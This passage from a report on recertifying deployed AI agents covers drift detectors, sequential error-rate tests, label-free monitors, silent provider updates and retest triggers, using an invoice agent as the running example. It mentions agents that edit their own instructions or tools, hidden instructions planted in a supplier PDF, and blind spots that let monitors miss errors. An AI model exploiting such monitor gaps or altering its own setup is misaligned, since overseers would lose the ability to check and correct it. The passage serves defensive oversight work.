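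*Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* used such detectors on the German company's 70,774 purchases. A model trained on the first 2,000 orders predicted which of three delivery-time classes an order would fall into. Its overall accuracy on later orders was 54.0%, with a sharp drop after about 35,000 orders, around when the company automated more of its steps. Retraining the model after each alarm from Page-Hinkley, a detector that compares a value with its historical average, raised overall accuracy to 67.3%, but updating it continuously without a detector achieved 67.2%. Using both gave 69.4%. In the best configurations tested, accuracy was 70.1% with Page-Hinkley and 68.6% with ADWIN.

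These results show that adapting to change helped, but not whether the alarms were correct. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* points out that this kind of test does not separate the quality of the detector from the model's ability to adapt.

### Accuracy and delay on artificial logs

Researchers usually test detectors on artificial logs containing changes they planted. Maaradji and colleagues made 72 such logs from a textbook loan process with 15 activities, switching between two versions of the process after every 10% of the cases. Their method had an F1 score above 0.9 and an average delay below 40 cases. Gradual drifts were harder to detect, with an F1 score of about 0.8 for most kinds of change and a delay of about 100 cases. On 68 logs of the same design, Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues reported nearly perfect scores and delays under 10 cases.

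Those delays of under 10 cases show how accurately the method dates a change in hindsight. It can report a change only after reading about 100 further cases, because it requires 100 flagged windows in a row. For a certificate, the time until the alarm matters more than the accuracy of the date.

The most useful comparison is *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection* (Adams, Pitsch and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight detectors on artificial logs with 132 sudden drifts in total. A drift counted as found if the detector placed it within about 200 cases of the true date. The table shows five of the eight detectors.

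| Detector | F1 score | Average dating error (cases) | Average share found per type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINV (which steps follow which) | 0.86 | 54 | 85% |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.83 | 44 | 88% |
| J-measure (how well one step predicts another) | 0.79 | 53 | 77% |
| LCDD (new or vanished pairs of steps) | 0.67 | 26 | 71% |
| ProDrift (Maaradji and colleagues) | 0.60 | 18 | 39% |

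No detector was best on every measure. ProDrift dated changes most accurately and raised few false alarms, but it missed many drifts. Its score was far below the 0.9 that its developers had reported on their own logs. The scores in the table are optimistic because Adams and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and reported the best result on each measure. A company can't choose settings this way because it doesn't know when its process changed.

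General detectors have similar problems. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that published rankings can change substantially under more careful testing, and that detectors trade speed against precision and the stability of their alarms. Average detection delays are also hard to compare across studies because they depend on the length of the data and the spacing of the drifts.

### A detector trained on images of logs

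Kraus and van der Aa (2025), in *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, trained a detector on examples instead of designing a test by hand. They divide a log into 200 windows, count how often each step directly follows each other step within each window, and compute the similarity of every pair of windows. The result is a square image in which a sudden drift appears as a sharp boundary between two blocks. They trained an image-recognition model on 40,000 artificial logs to locate all four types of drift.

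On 7,500 further logs, the model's F1 score for locating changes was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best older method. These logs came from the same generator as the training data, which favors the new model. But it also did better on 115 logs from other sources, scoring 0.92 against 0.79. (Kraus and van der Aa chose the number of windows for these logs after seeing the results, as they did with the settings of the older methods.)

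Noise made some older methods much worse at finding changes. When 30% of cases contained random errors, the share of changes that ProDrift found fell from 60% to 0.2%, while the new model's share fell only from 78% to 75%. The new model also correctly identified nearly all of the 1,834 logs without drift as stable, but about 9% of the logs it passed as stable did contain drift. Kraus and van der Aa describe this 9% as false alarms, but by their own figures these were missed drifts.

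For now, the model is a tool for reviewing past records, because it needs a whole log to make an image. A company would have to rerun it regularly to use it as an alarm.

### Real logs

The best evidence from real work comes from an Australian insurer. In a log of 4,509 motor claims over 13 months, Maaradji and colleagues found three sudden drifts. A business analyst at the company matched them to one major and two minor releases of its claims software. In 2,577 claims for another of the insurer's brands, their method detected one gradual drift. It coincided with a trial that required customers to use the company's preferred repairer, starting with selected claims. An older method detected a gradual drift at a different time, and the analyst could not connect that drift to any change.

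This shows that the alarms can correspond to real changes, but not how many changes the method missed. The same analyst also checked both logs after seeing the results, and an analyst who knows of many software releases could probably find one near almost any date.

Nobody can score a detector on a real log without a complete list of changes. Adams and colleagues left out real logs because a detector that found a genuine but unlisted change would seem to have raised a false alarm. When Kraus and van der Aa applied their model to a hospital log, it found a drift in June 2006. An earlier visual method had placed one in July 2006 and another in November 2005, and no one knows which result is right.

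Results will probably be worse on real logs than on artificial ones. The changes planted in artificial logs are mostly abrupt, while in a real process a shortcut may spread among clerks over months. Real cases also vary more. The hospital log has 981 different sequences of steps in 1,143 cases, so a test that counts whole patterns has very few repeats to work with. Maaradji and colleagues recommend comparing relations between pairs of steps when a process varies this much.

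Drifts are probably also rarer in real logs than in artificial ones. Suppose a detector finds every drift and raises one false alarm per 2,000 cases. In an artificial log with nine drifts in 2,500 cases, about 88% of its alarms are correct. At a company with 10,400 cases and two drifts a year, the same detector raises about five false alarms a year, and only 28% of its alarms are correct.

### Using the alarms for certification

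The main argument for such alarms is that they save staff time and can come early. Checking 200 of an agent's decisions a week takes staff time, and some errors come to light only months later, whereas a detector needs only the log. It could flag changes that staff haven't noticed, like those at the dermatology clinics, and changes that haven't yet reached the agent. For example, the insurer tried out its repairer policy on selected claims first, so it could have tested an agent that handled other claims before extending the policy to them.

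Many alarms would have nothing to do with the agent's accuracy. A detector would flag the start of flu season every year, and it might flag clerks who enter the due date before the amount. One of the insurer's software changes replaced a manual invoice check with an automated one, which could be irrelevant to one agent and disastrous for another. After an alarm, someone has to find out what changed. Maaradji and colleagues describe a follow-up method that helps by reporting, for example, that two steps that used to occur in sequence now occur in parallel.

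A more serious problem is a rule change that leaves the steps the same, such as the lower loan threshold that raised the share of extensive checks from 30% to 40%. Neither Lu and colleagues' method nor Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues' method looks for such shifts between branches. A chi-square test can find them, but with two windows of 100 loans, χ² would typically be about 2.2, and it would take windows of nearly 200 loans each to exceed the limit of 3.84. If the lender raised the threshold for one kind of loan and lowered it for another, the overall share might not change at all.

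The detector can also miss a change when the agent handles the cases. If the company starts to require signed confirmations but the agent keeps paying without them, the log shows the same steps as before and the detector raises no alarm. To avoid this, the company can run the detector only on cases that people still handle. But if clerks handle a random 5% of 200 cases a week, collecting the 62 cases needed in the first example would take about six weeks instead of two days.

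An alarm is therefore a good reason to check the agent's recent decisions on the affected kind of case, but not to suspend the agent automatically. Five false alarms a year are tolerable if each takes an afternoon to check, but not if each stops the agent for a week. The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence and should not extend a certificate, because the detector may have missed a new threshold or been comparing the agent's old habits with themselves.

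## Monitoring an agent's errors after deployment

The detectors in the previous section monitor the process, so many of their alarms are for changes that don't make the agent perform worse. A company can instead monitor the agent's errors to detect a harmful shift, which is a change in conditions that raises the error rate beyond a set tolerance. People check a random sample of the agent's decisions, and the company needs a rule for deciding when they have found too many errors to be explained by chance.

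### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

Running an ordinary significance test every week, and raising an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05, makes a false alarm increasingly likely over time. If the agent's error rate is exactly at the permitted limit, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 52 independent weekly tests is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. This chance rises more slowly if each test uses all the results since the start instead of only the latest week's, because consecutive tests then share most of their data, but it keeps rising.

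*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a simulation of an ordinary confidence bound set to be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate met this target when each sample was looked at once, but soon exceeded it when the bound was recomputed as data came in. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's work. Repeating a test at the 5% level after every new result gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

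The company could divide the 5% among the 52 tests. Each would then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and a week's error rate would have to exceed the limit by 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.6. This is valid, but it makes real problems harder to detect, and the company has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

### A test that allows any number of looks

A sequential test keeps the false-alarm rate fixed however often anyone looks. One way to build such a test is as a betting game. A skeptic starts with $1 and, before each checked invoice, bets that the agent got it wrong. The odds are fair if the agent's true error rate is m and unfavorable if it is lower. After t invoices the skeptic has

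K_t(m) = product of [1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − m)] over invoices i = 1 to t

Zᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which the skeptic must choose before seeing the result. If the error rate is at most m, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the skeptic. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the skeptic's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars to δ. With δ = 0.025, the skeptic has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching $40.

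Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bets to compare an agent's current error rate with its rate in the original test. Their method has these parts:

- The source risk, R_S, is the agent's true error rate on cases like those in the original test. The company only has an estimate, so it computes an upper confidence bound U_S, which is too low with probability at most δ_S.
- The tolerance, ε_tol, is the increase that the company is willing to accept.
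- The running lower bound, L_t, is the lowest error rate still plausible after t checked cases. It rules out every rate m at which the skeptic would already have reached 1/δ_T dollars. The chance that it ever exceeds the true rate is at most δ_T.

The company raises an alarm when

L_t > U_S + ε_tol

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. A company whose certificate sets a fixed ceiling, such as 13%, can compare L_t with that ceiling and doesn't need U_S.

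### Five weeks of audited invoices

Suppose the invoice agent made 100 errors in its original test of 1,000 cases. With δ_S = 0.025, U_S is about 12%. The company accepts a rise of 3 percentage points, so it should raise an alarm when L_t exceeds 15%. It also sets δ_T to 0.025, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Each week, people check 20 of the agent's 200 decisions. The skeptic always bets λ = 1.18, which is the best choice if the error rate has risen to 30%. At m = 15%, each error doubles the skeptic's money and each correct decision reduces it by about 18%.

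| Week | Errors in 20 | Error rate so far | Skeptic's money at m = 15% | Lower bound L_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15.0% | $0.29 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22.5% | $1.25 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 26.7% | $12.77 | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 26.3% | $22.22 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 6 | 27.0% | $93.84 | 15.7% |

In week 5 the skeptic's wealth passes $40, the lower bound passes 15%, and the company raises an alarm. An ordinary test at the 2.5% level would have been significant in week 3. The alarm comes two weeks later because this method allows the company to look every week.

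This version of the bound assumes a constant error rate. When the rate changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, on the average error rate since monitoring began. As with DDM in the previous section, this average responds slowly to a rise in errors after a long period with few. If the agent's error rate was 10% for 40 weeks and then jumped to 30%, the true average would take more than 13 weeks to pass 15%, even if people checked every invoice.

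To avoid this delay, the company can start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. The average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps, or 100 weeks if δ is 1%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on image classifiers. They took a network trained on clean handwritten digits and gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although people would find them the easiest to read. In another experiment, fog over photographs was consistently harmful only at its most severe level. A detector that reacts to any change in the images could not have distinguished the harmful changes from the others. But the researchers had the correct label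 for every image, whereas a company has to pay someone to check each invoice.

### Monitoring without checked outcomes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the human checks with a second model that estimates where the first one errs. They train this error estimator on cases with known answers, and it flags a case as a likely error when its estimate is above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff to catch as many errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, the method tracks only the share of cases flagged.

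Suppose the invoice agent was wrong on 10% of past invoices, and the estimator flagged 8%, made up of real errors on 7% of all invoices and false flags on 1%. If the estimator later flags 20% of invoices, and false flags are still at most 1% of invoices, the agent must be wrong on at least 19%. The method subtracts margins for chance from the 19% and compares the result with the tolerance plus an upper bound on the original 10% error rate.

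The calculation assumes that false flags do not become more common, which the company can't verify without checked outcomes. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, but when it failed, the rate of false flags usually rose by less than 1 percentage point.

In tests on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, the method found 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the estimator's predictions as the true errors found 67%, with 41% of alarms false. In a harder test on US census data, models trained on one state's 2014 records predicted incomes in other states and later years. The method found 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% of alarms false.

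These results come from a more sensitive version of the test, which in the invoice example would compare the 19% with the original 7% instead of the 10%. This version can raise an alarm because the estimator has got better at spotting errors, even if the agent makes no more of them. The stricter version had fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful shifts.

The most serious weakness is concept drift. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for a manager's review from $50,000 to $25,000, as in the first section. The agent now wrongly pays $30,000 invoices, but these look the same as before, and the estimator was trained on old cases in which paying them was correct, so the share of flagged invoices stays the same and no alarm goes off. The guarantee still holds because the assumption about false flags does, but it covers only false alarms, not missed ones. Conversely, if a new supplier's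 invoices look odd but are easy to handle, the estimator may flag many of them and set off a false alarm.

### Combining a few checked cases with many estimated ones

A company that can check some cases can use them to correct a model's estimates for the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current error rate as

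η · (judge's error rate on unchecked cases) + (true error rate on checked cases) − η · (judge's error rate on checked cases)

The judge is any model that predicts the correct answers, and η sets the weight of its predictions. Suppose people check 20 of the week's 200 invoices and find 3 errors (15%), while the judge flags 2 of the same 20 (10%) and 12% of the other 180. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 15% − 10% = 17%.

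The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is inaccurate, because the judge's mistakes on checked and unchecked cases cancel out. This works only if people check a random sample of cases. If they check only invoices that suppliers complain about, the correction will be wrong for the others.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and the judge marks 10% of cases as wrong, including 7% where the agent really is wrong. With 20 checks alone, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Adding the judge with the best weight, η = 0.6, lowers it to 5.2 points, about the same as 33 checks without the judge. But if the judge's marks were unrelated to the real errors and the company used η = 1, the standard error would rise to 9.7 points. The method therefore sets η from recent data, so that a useless judge gets little weight.

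The estimates feed into the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model answering exam and medical questions, with one labeled answer and 15 unlabeled ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm around step 500 on average, compared with step 530 using only the labeled answers. When the method chose η, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge tested and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

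The saving is useful but modest. Even the faster method needed about 220 labeled answers after the limit was passed to raise an alarm, which would take 11 weeks at 20 checks a week. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a total false-alarm probability of up to 25% in their standard setup, and allowing fewer false alarms would lengthen the delay. In an image experiment, their method raised an alarm within the period tested, while a method that used no labels did not.

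If the vendor updates the judge, the estimate remains correct on average, because people's checks measure the new judge's mistakes. A company that relies on the judge alone lacks this protection. Li's remedy is to keep a fixed set of cases with human labels and have the judge regrade them regularly. Changes in the agent's work cannot affect these grades, so a shift in them shows that the judge has changed. In all 60 runs, this method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another and attributed it to the judge. With a stricter grading prompt, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

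### What a weekly audit can detect

The number of checks needed grows quickly as the rise in errors gets smaller. For the betting test with a limit of θ = 15%, an agent whose true error rate is p will set off the alarm after about

ln(1/δ_T) / [p · ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ))]

checked cases. With δ_T = 0.025, this gives:

| True error rate | Checks needed | Time at 20 checks a week | Time at 100 checks a week |
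|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 | 3 weeks | Half a week |
| 25% | 109 | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| 20% | 408 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 17% | 2,435 | 2.3 years | 24 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that monitoring starts when the error rate rises and that the skeptic bets the best amount for the new rate, which nobody would know. With 20 checks a week, the company could easily miss a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20% for several months. Even if it checked all 200 decisions, it would need about 12 weeks to detect a rate of 17%. A week with no errors in the checked invoices also proves little, because an agent with an error rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

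Errors concentrated in one kind of case are even harder to detect. Suppose services make up a tenth of invoices, and the agent's error rate on them jumps from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 12%, which is below the limit, so the test is not supposed to raise an alarm. In Li's experiments, a test on pooled results never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did.

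Each separate test adds another chance for a false alarm. To compensate with ten groups of invoices, the skeptic has to reach $400 instead of $40 in a group, which takes about 62% more checks. Detecting the jump in services would then take about 83 checked service invoices. A simple random sample of 20 invoices a week contains two service invoices on average, so this would take 42 weeks. If the company reserved 10 of its 20 weekly checks for services, it would take about 8 weeks, but the company would then have to weight the results by each group's share of invoices when it estimates the overall error rate.

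Random audits are also poor at catching rare, serious errors. If 1 invoice in 1,000 leads to a duplicate payment, checking 20 invoices a week will find about one a year. An automatic search for matching amounts and invoice numbers is far more useful for such errors than a larger sample.

### Long cases and late errors

Agents are harder to audit because a single case can involve dozens of actions. An agent that misreads a supplier's name at the start may then make ten related mistakes. Treating these as ten independent errors would invalidate the test's guarantee, so the company should count each case once, as right or wrong. Errors that cluster across cases, as described earlier, can also invalidate the guarantee.

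A company can also run a sequential test within a single case to stop the agent before it finishes. In *E-valuator* (2025), another model scores the agent's work after each step. The test compares how likely these scores would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

M_t = (probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (their probability in successful runs)

If the company stops the agent when M_t reaches 20, it should stop at most 5% of successful runs, according to the summary in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). This bound requires knowing both probabilities exactly. When the probabilities were estimated, a closely related rule exceeded its false-alarm target on two of three datasets, but E-valuator's own adjusted threshold stayed within the target on all the datasets tested. The probabilities are estimated from past runs, so process drift can also make them wrong.

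Monitors may also miss individual errors if the system around the agent is faulty. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in artificial accounting documents and had an early-stage agent system search them for unrecorded debts. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts worked together hid the difference, though the monitors did find those defects. The study tested one deliberately immature system, so it provides little evidence of how well monitoring works once such defects are fixed.

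Some errors appear only later in the process. An agent might post an invoice for the right amount to the wrong department, and nobody would notice until that department reviewed its budget. Auditors who look only at the invoice and the posting would mark the case as correct. The company should follow some of the sampled cases through to the payment, the supplier's statement and the accounts.

This takes time, and the timing can bias the test. If the company counts an error as soon as someone finds it but waits 60 days before counting a case as correct, the error rate will look too high at first. If it counts every case as correct until someone finds an error, the rate will look too low, as described earlier. The simplest solution is to enter every case in the test at the same age, for example 60 days after the agent's decision. The alarm then comes at least 60 days late, so the company also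 needs a faster test based on errors that people can see immediately. Yin and colleagues' correction for late errors is an alternative.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

All of these methods except the label-free one depend on people recognizing errors. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct invoices may stop looking closely. Suppose the agent's true error rate rises to 20% but reviewers overlook 40% of the errors. They report 12%, and the test with a 15% limit will probably never raise an alarm. More checks won't help if reviewers keep missing the same share.

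The company can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting invoices with known errors among the cases for review. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60%, and a reported error rate of 12% suggests a true error rate of 12% / 0.6 = 20%. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers can't tell which cases are planted. Even then, with only 50 planted errors, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

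Reviewers may do better to decide each sampled case before they see the agent's answer, as in the shadow running described earlier. This takes longer than approving a proposal, but a small sample of careful decisions is more useful than a large sample of approvals given without thought. The original test should use the same procedure. If experts graded the original test and busy clerks do the weekly audits, the agent's errors could rise unnoticed because the clerks are paying less attention.

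### How organizations monitor agents

The fullest official account of the practical difficulties is Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The document divides monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples for the invoice agent:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
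|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of invoices the agent wrongly pays |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Failed connections to the supplier database |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Reviewers approving without reading |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions in a supplier's PDF |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Payments without a required approval |
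| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Many small suppliers getting paid late |

NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of more than 250. The staff also reviewed papers, starting with 23 on monitoring and following citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into the six categories and into gaps, barriers and open questions. The workshops were not recorded, so the participants' statements come from notes.

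The main gap across all six categories is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Other gaps are poor sharing of incident information and limited insight into how models work. For functionality, the category closest to this section's tests, participants wanted better ways to set baselines and thresholds. They also reported too few cases with known correct answers, difficulty detecting drift, and the burden of tracking performance over long periods. One participant warned that people tend to ignore feedback surveys unless they are unhappy, which is a good reason not to substitute complaints for a random audit.

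Human factors came up in a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants also asked how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Sequential tests partly answer the first question, since looking more often doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but a company still has to decide how large a rise in errors to tolerate.

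The document reports what experts found difficult, not how many organizations have each problem. Good field evidence of how common the problems are seems scarce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is based on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners. It concludes that teams make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, not better algorithms, but this conclusion doesn't show how often teams detect a rise in errors.

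*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, lists at least a dozen commercial tools for monitoring generative AI. According to Boston and colleagues, most of whom work for Reins AI, typical platforms record response times, the amount of text processed and whether runs finish, and they offer drift detection and AI judges. These measurements can all look normal while an agent pays invoices under last month's rule. To catch this error, the company using the agent still needs people who know the current rule to check a random sample of the agent's decisions.

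## Deciding when to certify again

A recertification trigger is a date, event or measurement that requires someone to retest or suspend a deployment. A company needs all three kinds because each misses different problems.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Retest every ten weeks | Slow changes that nobody has noticed | Any harm before the next date |
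| Event | Retest when an approval rule changes | Known changes, often before the agent makes an error | Informal shortcuts and unannounced updates |
| Measurement | Retest when audited errors rise | Unexpected problems, whatever their cause | Rare errors, and harm done while evidence accumulates |

Suppose the company plans to lower the threshold for a manager's review from $50,000 to $25,000 on 1 November. With an event trigger, a tester can check the agent in October. Weekly audits could catch a problem only after the agent had wrongly paid some invoices of $30,000. Even then, if those invoices were 3% of the total, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 13%, and the audit alarm, set at 15%, would not go off.

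Event triggers depend on people reporting events. The purchasing manager who lowers the threshold has to know that an agent relies on it. At the dermatology clinics described earlier, the hospital changed its access controls and the clinics' staff didn't notice.

### Updates that a provider does not announce

Most agents use a model that runs on someone else's servers, and the provider can change it without telling the company. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting services disclose. All nine providers offer versioned model names, but only two publish which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

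No provider lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in its published safety tests. One person scored the providers from public information, and the co-author then checked the evidence. The hosting service Replicate, however, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the same version is running.

Moving a model to another host is also a change. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. Requesting a dated version helps but does not guarantee consistent behavior, as the shift in GPT-4.1's startup investments showed.

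*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that costs about 14 cents a year per model. Every hour, it sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the check compares the averages of two consecutive days. It detected small deliberate changes to models at least as well as two methods costing $146 and $332 a year.

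They applied the check to 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be about a 35% chance of at least one change during a six-month certificate. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details.

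Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway return the probabilities the check needs. An alarm also doesn't show that an agent has become worse, since new hardware can cause one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users with no inside access to the model.

A fixed set of cases can reveal a change in the agent, just as it can in an AI judge. If the company runs the whole agent every week on the same 200 or so invoices with known answers, any shift in the results too large to be chance must come from the model, the instructions or the tools. This test costs more than sending one letter, but it measures errors that matter to the company. It can't detect a change in the company's own rules, because the known answers would then be out of date.

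Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers share more of this work by repeating their full evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals shift substantially, updating their documentation when its answers drift, and disclosing changes to components such as content filters. Each disclosure would be an event trigger for a company using the model.

### From trigger to response

Few changes justify a complete retest. The table shows one possible set of responses for the invoice agent.

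| What changed | Note it | Retest part | Retest all | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider changes its price | The hourly check detects a shift | A new version replaces the old one | Errors on the fixed invoices jump |
| Instructions | Someone corrects a typo | Someone rewords one rule | Someone rewrites most of them | An unauthorized person edits them |
| Tools | A tool the agent never uses changes | A database delivers dates in a new format | The agent gets a tool that can alter records | A tool posts invoices twice |
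| Permissions | The agent loses access it never used | The invoice limit rises from $10,000 to $15,000 | The agent may now release payments | The agent has access that nobody approved |
| Process rules | Clerks enter the due date before the amount | The threshold for a manager's review falls | New purchasing software changes most steps | The agent is breaking a new rule |
| Case mix | Services rise from 10% to 12% of invoices | Several suppliers adopt a new format | The agent takes over another subsidiary's invoices | Many forged invoices arrive |
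| Audited errors | One week is slightly worse than usual | Errors rise for one kind of invoice | The error rate approaches the limit | The alarm shows that it exceeds the limit |
| Date | The certificate is halfway through its period | | The expiry date is a few weeks away | The date passes without a retest |

The response depends on which decisions the change could affect and how much harm the agent could do before the test finishes. During a suspension, work can continue with people approving each of the agent's proposals or taking over only the affected kind of invoice.

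A new model version calls for a full retest even if the provider reports better average scores. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes earlier research on "negative flips", which are tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors on 1,000 invoices, and a new model version corrects 30 of them but makes 20 new ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 9%, but if all 20 new errors concern one supplier, that supplier may have a serious problem.

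A partial retest after a rule change needs new correct answers. For the lower review threshold, experts could mark the correct action under the new rule for past invoices between $25,000 and $50,000. The tester should add a random sample of other invoices in case the new instruction has made the agent worse at something else.

The company should compare each change with the certified setup, not with last week's. Otherwise someone could raise the invoice limit from $10,000 to $40,000 in six steps of $5,000, none of which would lead to a full retest.

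Some agents change their own setup, for example by installing a tool or editing their instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a code computed from its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would then invalidate the credentials until someone authorizes the agent again. This check would be hard to evade, but an agent that saves a note after every invoice would lose its access each time. For such an agent, the company would have to exclude routine memory updates when computing the code and test their effects separately.

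### Listing the triggers in the certificate

If the company chooses its triggers after a change has happened, whoever wants to keep the agent running can argue that the change was minor. The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose for financial firms therefore lists them in advance. For a deployment D, it first defines the scope

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

and then adds the evidence and conditions:

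P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier, from T0 (cannot act) to T4 (acts without approval within enforced limits) | T3: handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure |
| O | Operational design domain, the setting in which the agent may work | Invoices under $10,000 from suppliers on file |
| A⁺, A⁻ | Permitted and prohibited kinds of action | May read, compare and post; may not release payments |
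| C | Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent | Restricted login and a log of every action |
| E | Evidence, with the source of each item | A test on 1,000 recent invoices |
| F | Floors, conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score | No attempt to release a payment |
| V | Validity period and the changes that end it early | One month, or a new model version |
| I | Issuer, subject, method, version and signatures | Signed by the agent's owner and the issuer |

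Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical safeguard, and a change to the model or its harness that could alter tested behavior. Reviewers' behavior can also invalidate a Profile, even if nobody changes the configuration. Tier T2 requires a person to approve every material action, so if the approval log shows that people accept everything by reflex, the deployment is operating at T3 and the claim no longer holds.

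Hsu and colleagues set a validity period of one month in both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, but give no data to support that choice. They also mention a stricter option, in which the Profile expires automatically every N days unless someone reasserts it or revalidates it with fresh information. This is a good default because the certificate then lapses if someone forgets the review. Reasserting could become a formality, though, so at least some renewals should require new test results.

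In the draft, Hsu and colleagues leave it as an open research question which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. They also have not yet tried the Profile on real deployments.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026) offers a way to connect triggers to evidence. It presents a framework for validating agents in drug development, based on 113 publications, a comparison of regulations and 18 expert interviews. The framework's record of each decision to approve an agent includes the claims that must be true for the approval to stand, the system setup the approval covers, and the changes or failures that would undermine a claim.

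One claim about the invoice agent might be that it holds every service invoice that lacks a signed confirmation. A new confirmation form would undermine that claim but not the claim that the agent adds amounts correctly, so the tester would know what to retest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and similar systems, likewise recommends linking each change to the claims and tests it affects.

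VITAL also sets the depth of testing by a risk score:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A runs from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behavior over time. The multipliers rise from 1 to 1.5 as actions become harder to undo or explain, and the patient multiplier reaches 3 when the agent directly affects care. A system that recommends sites for a clinical trial scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, a moderate risk. One that weighs trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, a very high risk.

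Burugupalli and colleagues allow other industries to replace the patient multiplier with one for their own kind of harm. If the invoice agent only recommends actions, it might score 5 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 6.3, or moderate. If it is allowed to post invoices itself, it might score 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.9, or high. Giving it that permission would therefore call for more thorough testing.

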